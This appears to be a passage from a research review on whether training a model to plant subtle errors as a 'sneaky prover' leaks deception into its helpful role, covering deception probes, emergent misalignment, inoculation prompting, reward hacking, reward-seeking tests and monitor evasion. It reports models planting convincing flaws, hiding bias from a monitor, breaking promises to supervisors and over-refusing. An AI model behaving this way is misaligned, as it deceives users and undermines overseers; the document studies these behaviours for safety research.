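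Across many kinds of lie, however, the best persona direction worked well in three of the four models. In Llama, its average AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Adding the direction while Llama answered 27 role-play questions reduced how often the model disclosed an awkward fact from 0.48 to 0.20, possibly by making it talk like the deceptive characters. These results support a mixed account, in which one direction represents a deceptive manner and another represents what the model knows.

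When the sneaky prover plants a flaw in a solution, it writes persuasively and often knows the right answer. If the helpful prover shared only the persuasive style, that would suggest both roles use the same skill of pleasing the verifier. Deception would have leaked into the helpful role only if the helpful prover also wrote wrong answers to problems whose right answers it knew.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result for honest and deceptive statements with identical wording. It compares two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed from the transcripts, a detector distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995. The detector had been trained on 163,016 other transcripts from 28 families of data. It is a small neural network that combines information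 from many layers and words, so it may have learned to detect several kinds of lie separately. The result shows that lies can leave traces that transfer to new cases, but those traces could be either a mixture of separate features or a single common direction.

### Playing a deceiver and being trained as one

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that a model told to deceive may only be role-playing, like an actor who speaks false lines without trying to mislead the audience. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, and it described its own ramrod posture and steady voice as if writing fiction. A detector trained on such examples might learn to recognise role-play or obedience and miss a model that is really trying to mislead.

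This objection applies to most of the studies above. It may also apply to a sneaky prover, even though the prover earned its reward by getting wrong solutions past an actual verifier, because a trained behaviour can be a reflex. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception from tactical deception, where the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner thinks.

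A closely related case is a model trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor or only picked up a habit. A sneaky prover could likewise learn to misread one number whenever the "dishonest mode" paragraph is present, without representing any reader, especially since OpenAI's prompts don't mention the verifier.

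Training therefore adds a difficulty that prompting alone does not. Smith and colleagues expect low-level kinds of deception to use their own mechanisms by default. If a probe found nothing in common between the two roles, that could be because the sneaky role had become a reflex. The result would then be good evidence about this prover but not about one that plans its deceptions. Training might also change which answer the model treats as right under the sneaky prompt, so that its belief and its answer no longer conflict.

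One response is to look for knowing falsehoods instead of intent to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false. They accept a belief as established if, for example, the truth appears in the context or the model states it when nothing pushes it to lie. The sneaky translator in Kim and Lee's game meets the first condition because its prompt contains the correct answer. For OpenAI's prover, researchers could test the second condition by giving the model the same problem without a role prompt. Smith and colleagues warn that role-play and shifting beliefs complicate this approach too. But whether the two roles share the features that produce knowing falsehoods is a narrower question than whether either role intends to deceive.

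Researchers could also test directly whether the sneaky prover is acting on reflex by telling it that its reader will redo every multiplication. A prover that takes its reader into account should switch to misreading the problem, while one acting on reflex should carry on as before.

### A direct test

The test needs four networks: the starting model and three provers trained from it, one in both roles, one only in the helpful role and one only in the sneaky role. All three provers should train against equally strong verifiers, and the two-role prover should get as much training in each role as the prover trained only in that role.

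Researchers would first choose problems that the starting model solves in, say, at least nine of ten attempts without a role prompt. They would count wrong solutions to these problems under the sneaky prompt as known errors. This selection matters because many ordinary mistakes come from problems a model can't solve at all. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that fewer than half of wrong solutions came from problems where the model had a realistic chance of success at the start. Researchers could create extra examples in the same way as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), whose dataset contains 1,400 solutions to 500 generated problems, with errors of known types inserted at known steps.

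The probe should learn to separate solutions with known errors from correct ones, all written under the same sneaky prompt, so that it can't use the prompt's wording to tell them apart. A fully trained sneaky prover writes few correct solutions, but earlier checkpoints from the same round would produce more.

Even this probe might respond to unintended errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on ordinary solutions to competition problems by Qwen2.5-3B. It predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUC of 0.95, although the model gave nearly the same confidence for wrong solutions as for right ones. The probe may only be picking up signs of difficulty in the calculation, though the paper describes the model as concealing what it knows. Removing the probe's direction improved accuracy by at most four percentage points.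 If a probe trained on the sneaky role flags the helpful prover's mistakes, it could be detecting the same signal.

One remedy is to measure a direction $e$ for accidental errors, and subtract its part from the known-error direction $k$. If both have length 1,

$$k'=k-(k\cdot e)\,e.$$

In two dimensions, let $e=(1,0)$ and $k=(0.8,0.6)$. Removing the component of $k$ along $e$ leaves $k'=(0,0.6)$. An accidental error that shifts the activations by $e$ scores 0.8 on $k$, close to the score of 1 for a planted error that shifts them by $k$. The accidental error scores 0 on $k'$. A real network may encode accidental errors along several directions, so researchers should train a new probe after each removal and remove its direction too, as Ying and colleagues did to isolate their directions.

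The next step is to apply $k'$ to three groups of solutions by the helpful prover: correct ones, errors on problems that are too hard for it, and errors on problems the starting model reliably solves. Leakage should appear mainly in the third group. Suppose that group contains 100 errors, 10 of them planted, and the probe flags 90% of planted errors and 5% of accidental ones. It would flag about 14 errors, compared with 5 for a helpful-only prover that made the same number of mistakes. That difference would be evidence of leakage, even though the probe couldn't reliably identify each planted error.

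Finally, researchers would add and remove $k'$ while each network writes under each prompt, and compare the effects with those of adding and removing random directions of the same size. The table lists the predictions for the two-role prover under the helpful prompt.

| Candidate answer | Scores of errors on solvable problems | Adding the direction | Removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate behaviours | Same as in the helpful-only prover | No more convincing errors than in the helpful-only prover | No effect |
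| Shared but unused skill | Same as in the helpful-only prover | Many more convincing errors than in the helpful-only prover | No effect |
| Leakage | Higher than in the helpful-only prover | More convincing errors | Fewer errors on solvable problems |

Testing whether the two roles share a skill of pleasing the verifier requires a direction other than $k'$, which separates wrong solutions from right ones. Researchers could find one by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring solutions of the same correctness. If the roles share this skill, the direction should be similar in both roles and in the helpful-only prover, but weaker in the starting model. Removing it should lower the verifier's scores for right and wrong solutions alike.

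The predictions in the table assume that $k'$ helps to produce planted errors. To check this, researchers can first remove $k'$ under the sneaky prompt and see whether the prover writes fewer flawed solutions, as it should if the assumption is right. If nothing changes, the direction is only a by-product, and its lack of effect under the helpful prompt means little. Luikham found that the last word of the prompt gave the best steering directions, while the words of the answer gave the best probes, so the test may need one direction for steering and another for probing.

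### What could mislead the test

The role prompt can still affect the results when researchers apply the probe under the helpful prompt, because the missing paragraph may shift all the scores together. To check for this, they could run the network on each finished solution under both prompts. If the score changes with the prompt but not with the solution, the probe is detecting the prompt. Repeating the test with reworded versions of the paragraph would show whether the result depends on particular words. Kim and Lee's prompts have another problem. Only the sneaky translator is given the correct answer, so a fair comparison would give it to the faithful translator too.

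The solutions' text may also reveal their origin, as it did to the small classifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* therefore counts a probe as using internal information only if its AUC is at least 0.05 higher than that of the best method that doesn't use activations. As another control, Al Zami and colleagues run the original model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If a probe worked just as well on the original model's activations, it would be responding to the text, not to anything prover training had added.

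A negative result is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on errors the prover was told to make may miss errors it makes unprompted. Researchers could check this by training another network to put deliberate flaws in 5% of its helpful solutions. If the probe missed those flaws, its failure to find any in the ordinary two-role prover's helpful solutions would be only weak evidence that there are none.

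Kim and Lee's reproduction of OpenAI's training would be a convenient place to start. Their rank-1 correction to each weight matrix, $b\,a^{\top}$, adds $(a\cdot h)\,b$ to the matrix's output for an input $h$. The correction can only move the output along $b$, and the role can affect only the size and sign of that movement. Features shared within that network would therefore partly result from the method. But a helpful-only prover and a sneaky-only prover trained in the same way would each have their own $b$. If those vectors were similar, the two roles would share directions without the method forcing them to.

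## Fine-tuning experiments: does behaviour trained under a prompt stay under it?

Nobody has yet run the internal test on a two-role prover, but researchers have run a simpler behavioural test on other models. They train a model to show an unwanted behaviour under one prompt, remove the prompt, and count how often the behaviour still appears. Most of these studies use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers.

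### Narrow training that spread

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe harmful behaviour spreading beyond the task it was trained on, a result they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated test questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions, while the rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

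In one control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model trained on these examples did not give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues suggest that whether misbehaviour spreads depends on the intent the training examples imply, as well as on what the answers contain. Other models learned to misbehave only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

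In another experiment, they prompted a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and deleted that prompt before using the sequences as training data. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Sneaky solutions might likewise do more harm if a developer reused them as training data without the sneaky prompt.

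*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the spread to internal features that represent types of character. Training on narrow sets of wrong answers activates these features, and strengthening or weakening them raises or lowers misalignment. The most influential one represents a "toxic persona". OpenAI also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't limited to training on fixed examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features, including some related to deception and manipulation, in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

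If trained behaviour spreads through the model's character, a prompt that casts the model as a tutor preparing a study aid should limit the spread. OpenAI's prover had little post-training, so it had no strong assistant character to corrupt, but this may not protect it. Betley and colleagues also saw emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning, at a higher rate than in the chat version.

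### Asking for the behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the teaching control into a method. They train the model with a system prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, then test it without that prompt. For example, they rewrote answers to GSM8K problems in Spanish and capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers normally picks up both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals.

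A second experiment looks more like training with two roles. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had a prompt asking for that language. Without the prompt, the trained model answered in French and never in Spanish. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a trigger and 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not. This model gave misaligned answers when a request contained the trigger and aligned answers otherwise.

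The method also works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated harmful answers to unrelated questions. A prompt close to OpenAI's sneaky one, which included the words "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort", had the same effect. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors didn't, so the prompt has to describe the behaviour.

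However, the models trained with the "malicious" prompt still wrote insecure code without it. Training under the prompt had confined their general malice to that prompt, but not this specific habit. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described only the malice. The training examples also included no secure code without the prompt, so nothing in training discouraged the habit in other settings. For a prover, the main concern is also a specific habit, that of planting errors.

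Tan and colleagues explain inoculation as a matter of surprise. If the prompt already makes the model likely to show a behaviour, training has less to change. Wichers and colleagues formalise a similar idea in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In simplified form, the change in a trait when the prompt is absent is

$$\Delta T_{\text{no prompt}}\approx k\,\big(T^{*}-T_0(s)\big),$$

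where $T_0(s)$ is how strongly the untrained model shows the trait under training prompt $s$, $T^*$ is the level that training aims for, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to other prompts. They tested this on style. When training favoured playful and brief answers and the prompt asked for brevity, the model became playful but hardly any briefer. If a prompt draws out more of a trait than training favours, the formula predicts that the trait will become weaker than before.

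### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in a model that had seemed to stop giving them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested such cues systematically in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and found that models that behave well on standard questions can misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data. The table combines their results with those from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026).

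| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | Request for a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | Request for a Python string | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | Request for class materials | 7.1% |
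| Qwen2.5-7B, bad advice under the "malicious" prompt | 1.2% | The "malicious" prompt | 48.1% |

The first two rows show that mixing in a large share of good examples can hide the behaviour without removing much of it. So the helpful half of a prover's training is not enough reason to expect the sneaky behaviour to fade under every prompt. Training on good examples afterwards works better. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the cue.

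The teaching result is most relevant to OpenAI's study-aid prompt. The cue asked for class materials and stated that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors", but it led to harmful answers. The effect varied between models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time under the same prompt.

Negating the training prompt may not suppress the behaviour either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples of a Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never took on the persona without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. They also often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an invented word that marks unsafe training data. Prompts that negated the instruction often still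 produced misaligned answers, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

Kwon and colleagues looked for a way to predict which prompts act as cues. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it answered, and measured how similar they were to the average for the training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' meaning. For a habit of writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't establish that similar activations cause the behaviour.

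### What this predicts for the sneaky prompt

These studies give good reasons to expect the sneaky behaviour to stay mostly under its own prompt. The "dishonest mode" paragraph names the specific behaviour and gives an innocent purpose for it. The helpful half of the training also rewards correct solutions when the paragraph is absent, which plays a similar role to the French examples used with the model that had learned Spanish under a prompt.

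The two role prompts are otherwise almost the same, and a trained behaviour tends to return under prompts similar to the one used in training. But the prover is also trained under the helpful prompt, where planting an error usually lowers its reward. The two prompts may also differ more in the activations they produce than in their wording. Long and colleagues found that an honest prompt left Llama's features close to their neutral state, while a dishonest one shifted them sharply. If that holds for provers, Kwon and colleagues' measure would place the helpful prompt far from the sneaky one.

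The greater risk is in prompts that training never included. A teacher might ask for a worked solution as a study aid and add that it must not contain a subtle flaw. That request shares several phrases with the sneaky prompt, and the prover was not trained to answer it correctly. An evaluation that used only the helpful prompt would not detect failures on prompts like this one.

The fine-tuning evidence therefore favours the second candidate answer over complete separation. In that answer, both roles could use the skill, but the helpful one doesn't. The evidence also suggests that leakage would be rare under the exact helpful prompt and more common under prompts that mix words from the helpful and sneaky prompts. However, most of these experiments count harmful opinions and advice, and none tests whether a model plants errors in mathematics.

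The closest match in content is a dataset of 6,000 trivia questions that Dubiński and colleagues call Obvious Lies. Its system prompt asks for incorrect answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. After training GPT-4.1 on such answers, they asked it the usual questions about unrelated topics. Under the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. With the self-written answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Training a model to lie about one topic under a prompt can thus make it misaligned on other topics when that prompt is present, even if it does not do so when the prompt is absent.

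### Why reinforcement learning may differ

A prover learns from solutions it has written itself, and the Obvious Lies result suggests that this helps containment. It isn't a reliable safeguard, because training on self-written answers did little for another model, Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning may help too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's lies, including the reasoning behind them reduced misaligned answers under the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, possibly because the reasoning explained each lie as something the user wanted. OpenAI's prover writes only the solution, so it would not get this benefit.

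The best evidence from reinforcement learning is a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading to get credit for work it hasn't done properly. Models that learned to do this in production training environments also became misaligned more broadly. A prompt that permitted the hacking during training reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use such prompts when training Claude. Ordinary safety training on chats removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

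The prompt that permits hacking has the same role as the sneaky prompt, so this result suggests that containment can survive reinforcement learning. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that the tests left out the training prompt. The tests therefore don't show how the models would have behaved under prompts that resembled it.

Training in the prover game also keeps pushing the model beyond what its prompt alone can elicit. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters, using the formula from Wichers and colleagues and the share of problems on which the sneaky prover fools the verifier. Suppose the untrained model fools the verifier on 30% of problems under the sneaky prompt, training raises the share to 90%, and $k=0.2$. The predicted rise under an unrelated prompt is $0.2\times 60=12$ percentage points. By a later round, the verifier has learned to catch the obvious errors, and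 the untrained model may succeed on only 5%. If training still reaches 90%, the predicted rise is 17 points.

So a fixed prompt may inoculate less well as the verifier improves. The "dishonest mode" paragraph explains why the model would write a flaw, but it doesn't explain any tricks the model discovers for getting flaws past this verifier. OpenAI resets the weights between rounds, which keeps these rises from adding up. The formula also leaves out helpful training, which should limit the rise under the helpful prompt.

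*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on alternating objectives can produce a separate behaviour for each setting, one strategy that works in all of them, or strategies that keep replacing one another. The result depends on how easily the model can tell the settings apart and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. A prover can tell its roles apart by the prompt, which favours separate behaviours. But both roles face the same verifier, so one strategy could work in both.

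### Pleasing the grader in both roles

Such a strategy is the third candidate answer, a shared skill of getting high scores. Containing behaviour by prompt would offer little protection against this strategy, because the helpful prompt would trigger it too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a strong form of this tendency. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help act alike whenever the grader rewards help. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

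They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature $f$ and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}),$$

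where the other authority always disagrees with the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of a prompt because a model may suspect that a preference stated in its prompt is a test.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. A late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also tended to grow on neutral matters of coding style, while gaps between authorities other than the grader changed little.

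*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports checks on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and in each case the largest gap favoured the authority the model was trained to flatter. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned reward hacking had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original.

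The growth during training may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit that earns reward on one task may be useless on another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts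 that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

By this reasoning, OpenAI's prover was unlikely to be a reward-seeker. It trained on one kind of problem, where habits of layout and phrasing could raise its scores even if it had no representation of a grader. A current model would be more likely to be a reward-seeker if it played both roles across many subjects after long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

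Habits can still spread through both roles. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict which traits grow during training. If each solution's trait score stays fixed, the average changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait $z$ and the reward $R$:

$$\Delta\bar z\propto\operatorname{Cov}(R,z).$$

In a test on GSM8K, a model underwent 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The sign of an internal feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature grew or shrank, though the size and path of the change differed between features.

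We can apply the same formula to the four solutions about Shawna's father that illustrated OpenAI's SRC reward. Solution A is wrong but very convincing, B is right and convincing, C is right but hard to follow, and D is wrong and clumsy. Suppose the prover writes all four equally often in each role.

| Trait | Covariance with reward, helpful | Covariance with reward, sneaky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
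| Convincing presentation (A and B) | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answer (A and D) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Well-hidden error (A only) | −0.19 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

Convincing presentation should become more common in both roles, as expected from the sum of the two rewards. Well-hidden errors earn reward only in the sneaky role, but their average value across the two roles is still positive. Training could therefore make them more common under both prompts until the network learns to separate the roles. After that, the negative value in the helpful column should make them less common again under the helpful prompt.

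Reward alone doesn't determine what the network ends up pursuing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against considering only reward-seeking, because similar motives can be just as plausible. Two provers could earn the same reward on every training problem even if one tries to satisfy the verifier and answer key while the other carries out its role prompt. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that the outcome depends on which patterns were likely before training. A model with a strong tendency to follow instructions might be more likely to learn to follow the role prompt.

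The two kinds of prover would behave differently on problems without an answer key. Under the helpful prompt, the prover that follows its role prompt would still try to be correct. The reward-seeking prover would have a reason to be correct only when it expected someone to check the answer, and would otherwise write whatever the verifier scores highly.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for reward-seeking. Researchers could give two copies of a trained prover different documents, one set saying that the grader checks answers to a certain type of problem against an answer key and the other saying that it doesn't. In both cases, users would want correct answers. If the helpful prover made more convincing errors when it believed there was no answer key, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. Running the same test on a helpful-only prover would show how much the sneaky role had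 added. A null result would be less informative, because a prover that gets high scores from the verifier through habit alone wouldn't respond to the documents.

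## Supplying flawed solutions without a trained sneaky prover

A developer worried about leakage can leave the sneaky role out of the helpful prover's training. The verifier still needs wrong solutions that look right, because it may accept kinds of error it has never seen. Those solutions can come from a solver's ordinary mistakes, from a person or an untrained model asked to insert a flaw, or from a second network trained to write errors. For each source, the developer has to confirm that the solutions are wrong, and find out how hard the errors are to spot and whether they become harder to spot as the verifier improves.

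### Mistakes that a solver makes anyway

The easiest way to get flawed solutions is to have a model try to solve each problem, then use the answer key to find the attempts that failed. This doesn't require training a model to mislead. Kirchner and colleagues trained their first verifier on such mistakes. They prompted the model to "be careful with calculations", so its wrong solutions were honest errors.

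Honest errors don't adapt to the verifier, though. OpenAI's later verifiers, which also learned from trained provers' solutions, generally took provers longer to fool than the first. Solvers also make fewer honest errors as they improve. In OpenAI's human study, about a third of the test problems yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions in 128 attempts. A solver that is right 99.9% of the time on every problem would make at least one mistake in 128 attempts on only about 12% of them.

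When questions are too hard for the verifier, a prover's ordinary mistakes can persuade it without any attempt to deceive. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered 198 graduate-level science questions honestly and got 47 wrong. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and accepted seven of those wrong answers unchanged (14.9%). On 513 questions from the more difficult Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32.1%) and only 24 of 96 right ones (25.0%).

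### A prover rewarded only for its score

As OpenAI's score-only prover is trained for high scores, it gradually starts to produce wrong answers that adapt to the verifier, even though it isn't instructed to make errors. The team calls repeated rounds of this training "iterative Goodharting". After each round, they collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint and mixed them into the next verifier's training data, keeping the total amount of data fixed.

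The verifiers generally became more robust from round to round, though those with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute sometimes became less robust. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before they could withstand the prover for the full 8,000 steps. With larger verifiers, the prover also reached a higher peak accuracy before its accuracy collapsed. The team tested one verifier, with 0.3% of the prover's compute, on sets in which half the solutions were correct, and it got better at giving a correct solution the highest score.

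The attacks with the SRC and CGC rewards showed that these verifiers did not reliably withstand provers that had to write wrong solutions. This is probably because a score-only prover has no need to write a wrong solution when a correct one scores well. Suppose the verifier gives the correct solution about Shawna's father a score of 2 and the wrong one ending in 75 a score of 1.9. The score-only prover writes the correct solution, so the verifier never sees the wrong one and doesn't learn to reject it. A sneaky prover would write the wrong solution and expose the weakness.

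OpenAI also has no evidence that this training helps human readers, since its flawed pilot study found no clear improvement.

Iterative Goodharting does not avoid training a misleading model. Its only prover is misleading by the end of each round, even though nobody asks it to be. To get a useful solver, a developer would have to stop training before the collapse or train another model against the finished verifier.

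### Asking an untrained model for a flaw

A developer can also give an untrained model something like OpenAI's "dishonest mode" paragraph and keep the solutions whose final answers are wrong. This requires no training, but the errors are only as subtle as the model can make them on its first attempt. Kim and Lee's untrained sneaky translator still revealed its deception, even though its prompt included the right answer.

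Newer models are better at deliberately defending wrong answers. When Sonnet did this on the same 198 science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers with the simpler deceptive prompt and 9.1% with the more strategic one. The difference between the two prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.307). Sonnet's prompt included the correct option each time, and Sonnet never switched to it.

Sonnet's deliberate errors fooled Haiku less often than its honest mistakes did. This may be because the deceptive prompt made Sonnet defend wrong answers even to easy questions, while honest mistakes occur mostly on hard ones. The difference is uncertain because there were only 47 honest mistakes. Still, when collecting flawed solutions this way, it is probably better to concentrate on problems that are hard for the verifier.

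A trained prover could exceed both rates, and the paper explicitly does not use them to estimate how often the verifier would accept false claims from an arbitrary prover. Given sampling error alone, the second rate could be from about 6% to 14%.

Training would also change the prover's strategy. If each defence of a wrong answer had an independent 9.1% chance of success, a prover that tried ten defences of each answer would succeed at least once on $1-0.909^{10}$, or about 61%, of the questions. Reinforcement learning makes successful outputs more probable, so a trained prover might learn to use a winning defence on its first attempt. The true figure would probably be lower than 61%, because some errors are easy to catch however the prover presents them, so attempts at the same question aren't independent. But a trained sneaky prover also learns from earlier runs what Haiku tends to miss,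 which Sonnet had no chance to do.

### Flaws inserted by people

In OpenAI's 2024 research on critic models, contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described each one. Whoever inserts a bug knows where it is, so this method supplies an explanation as well as a label. It works even without an answer key, and people can deliberately make the flaws subtle. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could insert the flaws instead, serving as a "tampering model" for training critics.

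The main obstacle is cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, point out that finding and labelling the errors of strong models takes experts, and that labels made for one model's output may not suit the next model's. Their method reduces the human share of the work. It starts from PRM800K, a set of 800,000 model-written solution steps that people have marked as right or wrong, so the mistakes people labelled are ones a model made by itself. Models then produce new errors.

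### Making correct cases harder

A verifier trained on increasingly subtle traps can also make the opposite error and reject sound solutions that look unusual. Adding noise to training examples can help. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* describes a system in which one role searches for documents and another answers from them or abstains. When the documents contain enough to answer the question, the researchers add irrelevant ones, which makes the case harder but leaves answering as the correct response. Without these examples, the answering role learned to abstain too readily, and average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks fell by 2.6 points, from 47.2%.

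The paper's simplified game shows how such over-caution can be optimal. Give bad evidence a weight of $\alpha$ in training and hard but sufficient evidence a weight of $\gamma$, and suppose the model answers correctly from the hard evidence with probability $c$. Accepting everything is then better than accepting only the easiest evidence if

$$\gamma c>\alpha.$$

If bad evidence has a weight of 3 and $c=0.6$, the hard cases need a weight above 5. Otherwise the model does best by refusing them all.

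This kind of noise produces hard cases that the verifier should accept, so it doesn't replace flawed solutions. It also doesn't adapt to the verifier. In mathematics, one could add true but irrelevant remarks to correct solutions so that the verifier doesn't learn to treat every digression as a trick.

The same experiments also compared sharing one set of low-rank weights between both roles with giving each role its own set. The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the separate version overtook it and its lead kept growing. Two sets have more trainable parameters than one, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that the roles interfere with each other when they share weights. If so, sharing can reduce accuracy even when both roles are cooperative, and a late drop in a helpful prover's accuracy would not have to involve deception.

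### A separate generator of wrong steps

SPC (Self-Play Critic) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with separate weights. One, the "sneaky generator", receives a problem and the beginning of a correct solution. It picks one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the last step to contain a subtle error of that type. The other, a critic that acts as the verifier, reads the solution up to that step, writes a short analysis and judges whether the step is correct.

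The generator first learns from 13,000 explanations of how to turn a correct step into an incorrect one, which GPT-4 wrote from pairs of steps in PRM800K. The critic first learns from about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels. The two models then play a game. The generator gets a reward of 1 if its step is wrong and the critic accepts it, and −1 if the critic catches the error or the step isn't wrong. The critic gets 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for an incorrect one.

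A single step usually can't be checked against an answer key, so SPC tests what each step leads to. The model that wrote the original solution continues the solution several times from the original step and several times from the replacement. The replacement counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the replacement never does.

In the problem about Shawna's father, the original step computes Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9, and the replacement computes it as 3 × 5 = 15. Suppose seven of eight continuations from the original end in the correct answer, 45, and all eight from the replacement end in 75. The success rates are 87.5% and 0%, so SPC keeps the pair. If one continuation from the replacement corrects the mistake and reaches 45, the replacement's success rate is 12.5% and SPC discards the pair, although the step is just as wrong.

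Chance can also make a harmless replacement look wrong. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ from either step and continues four times from each, the chance of a false label is

$$\left[4p^3(1-p)+p^4\right](1-p)^4.$$

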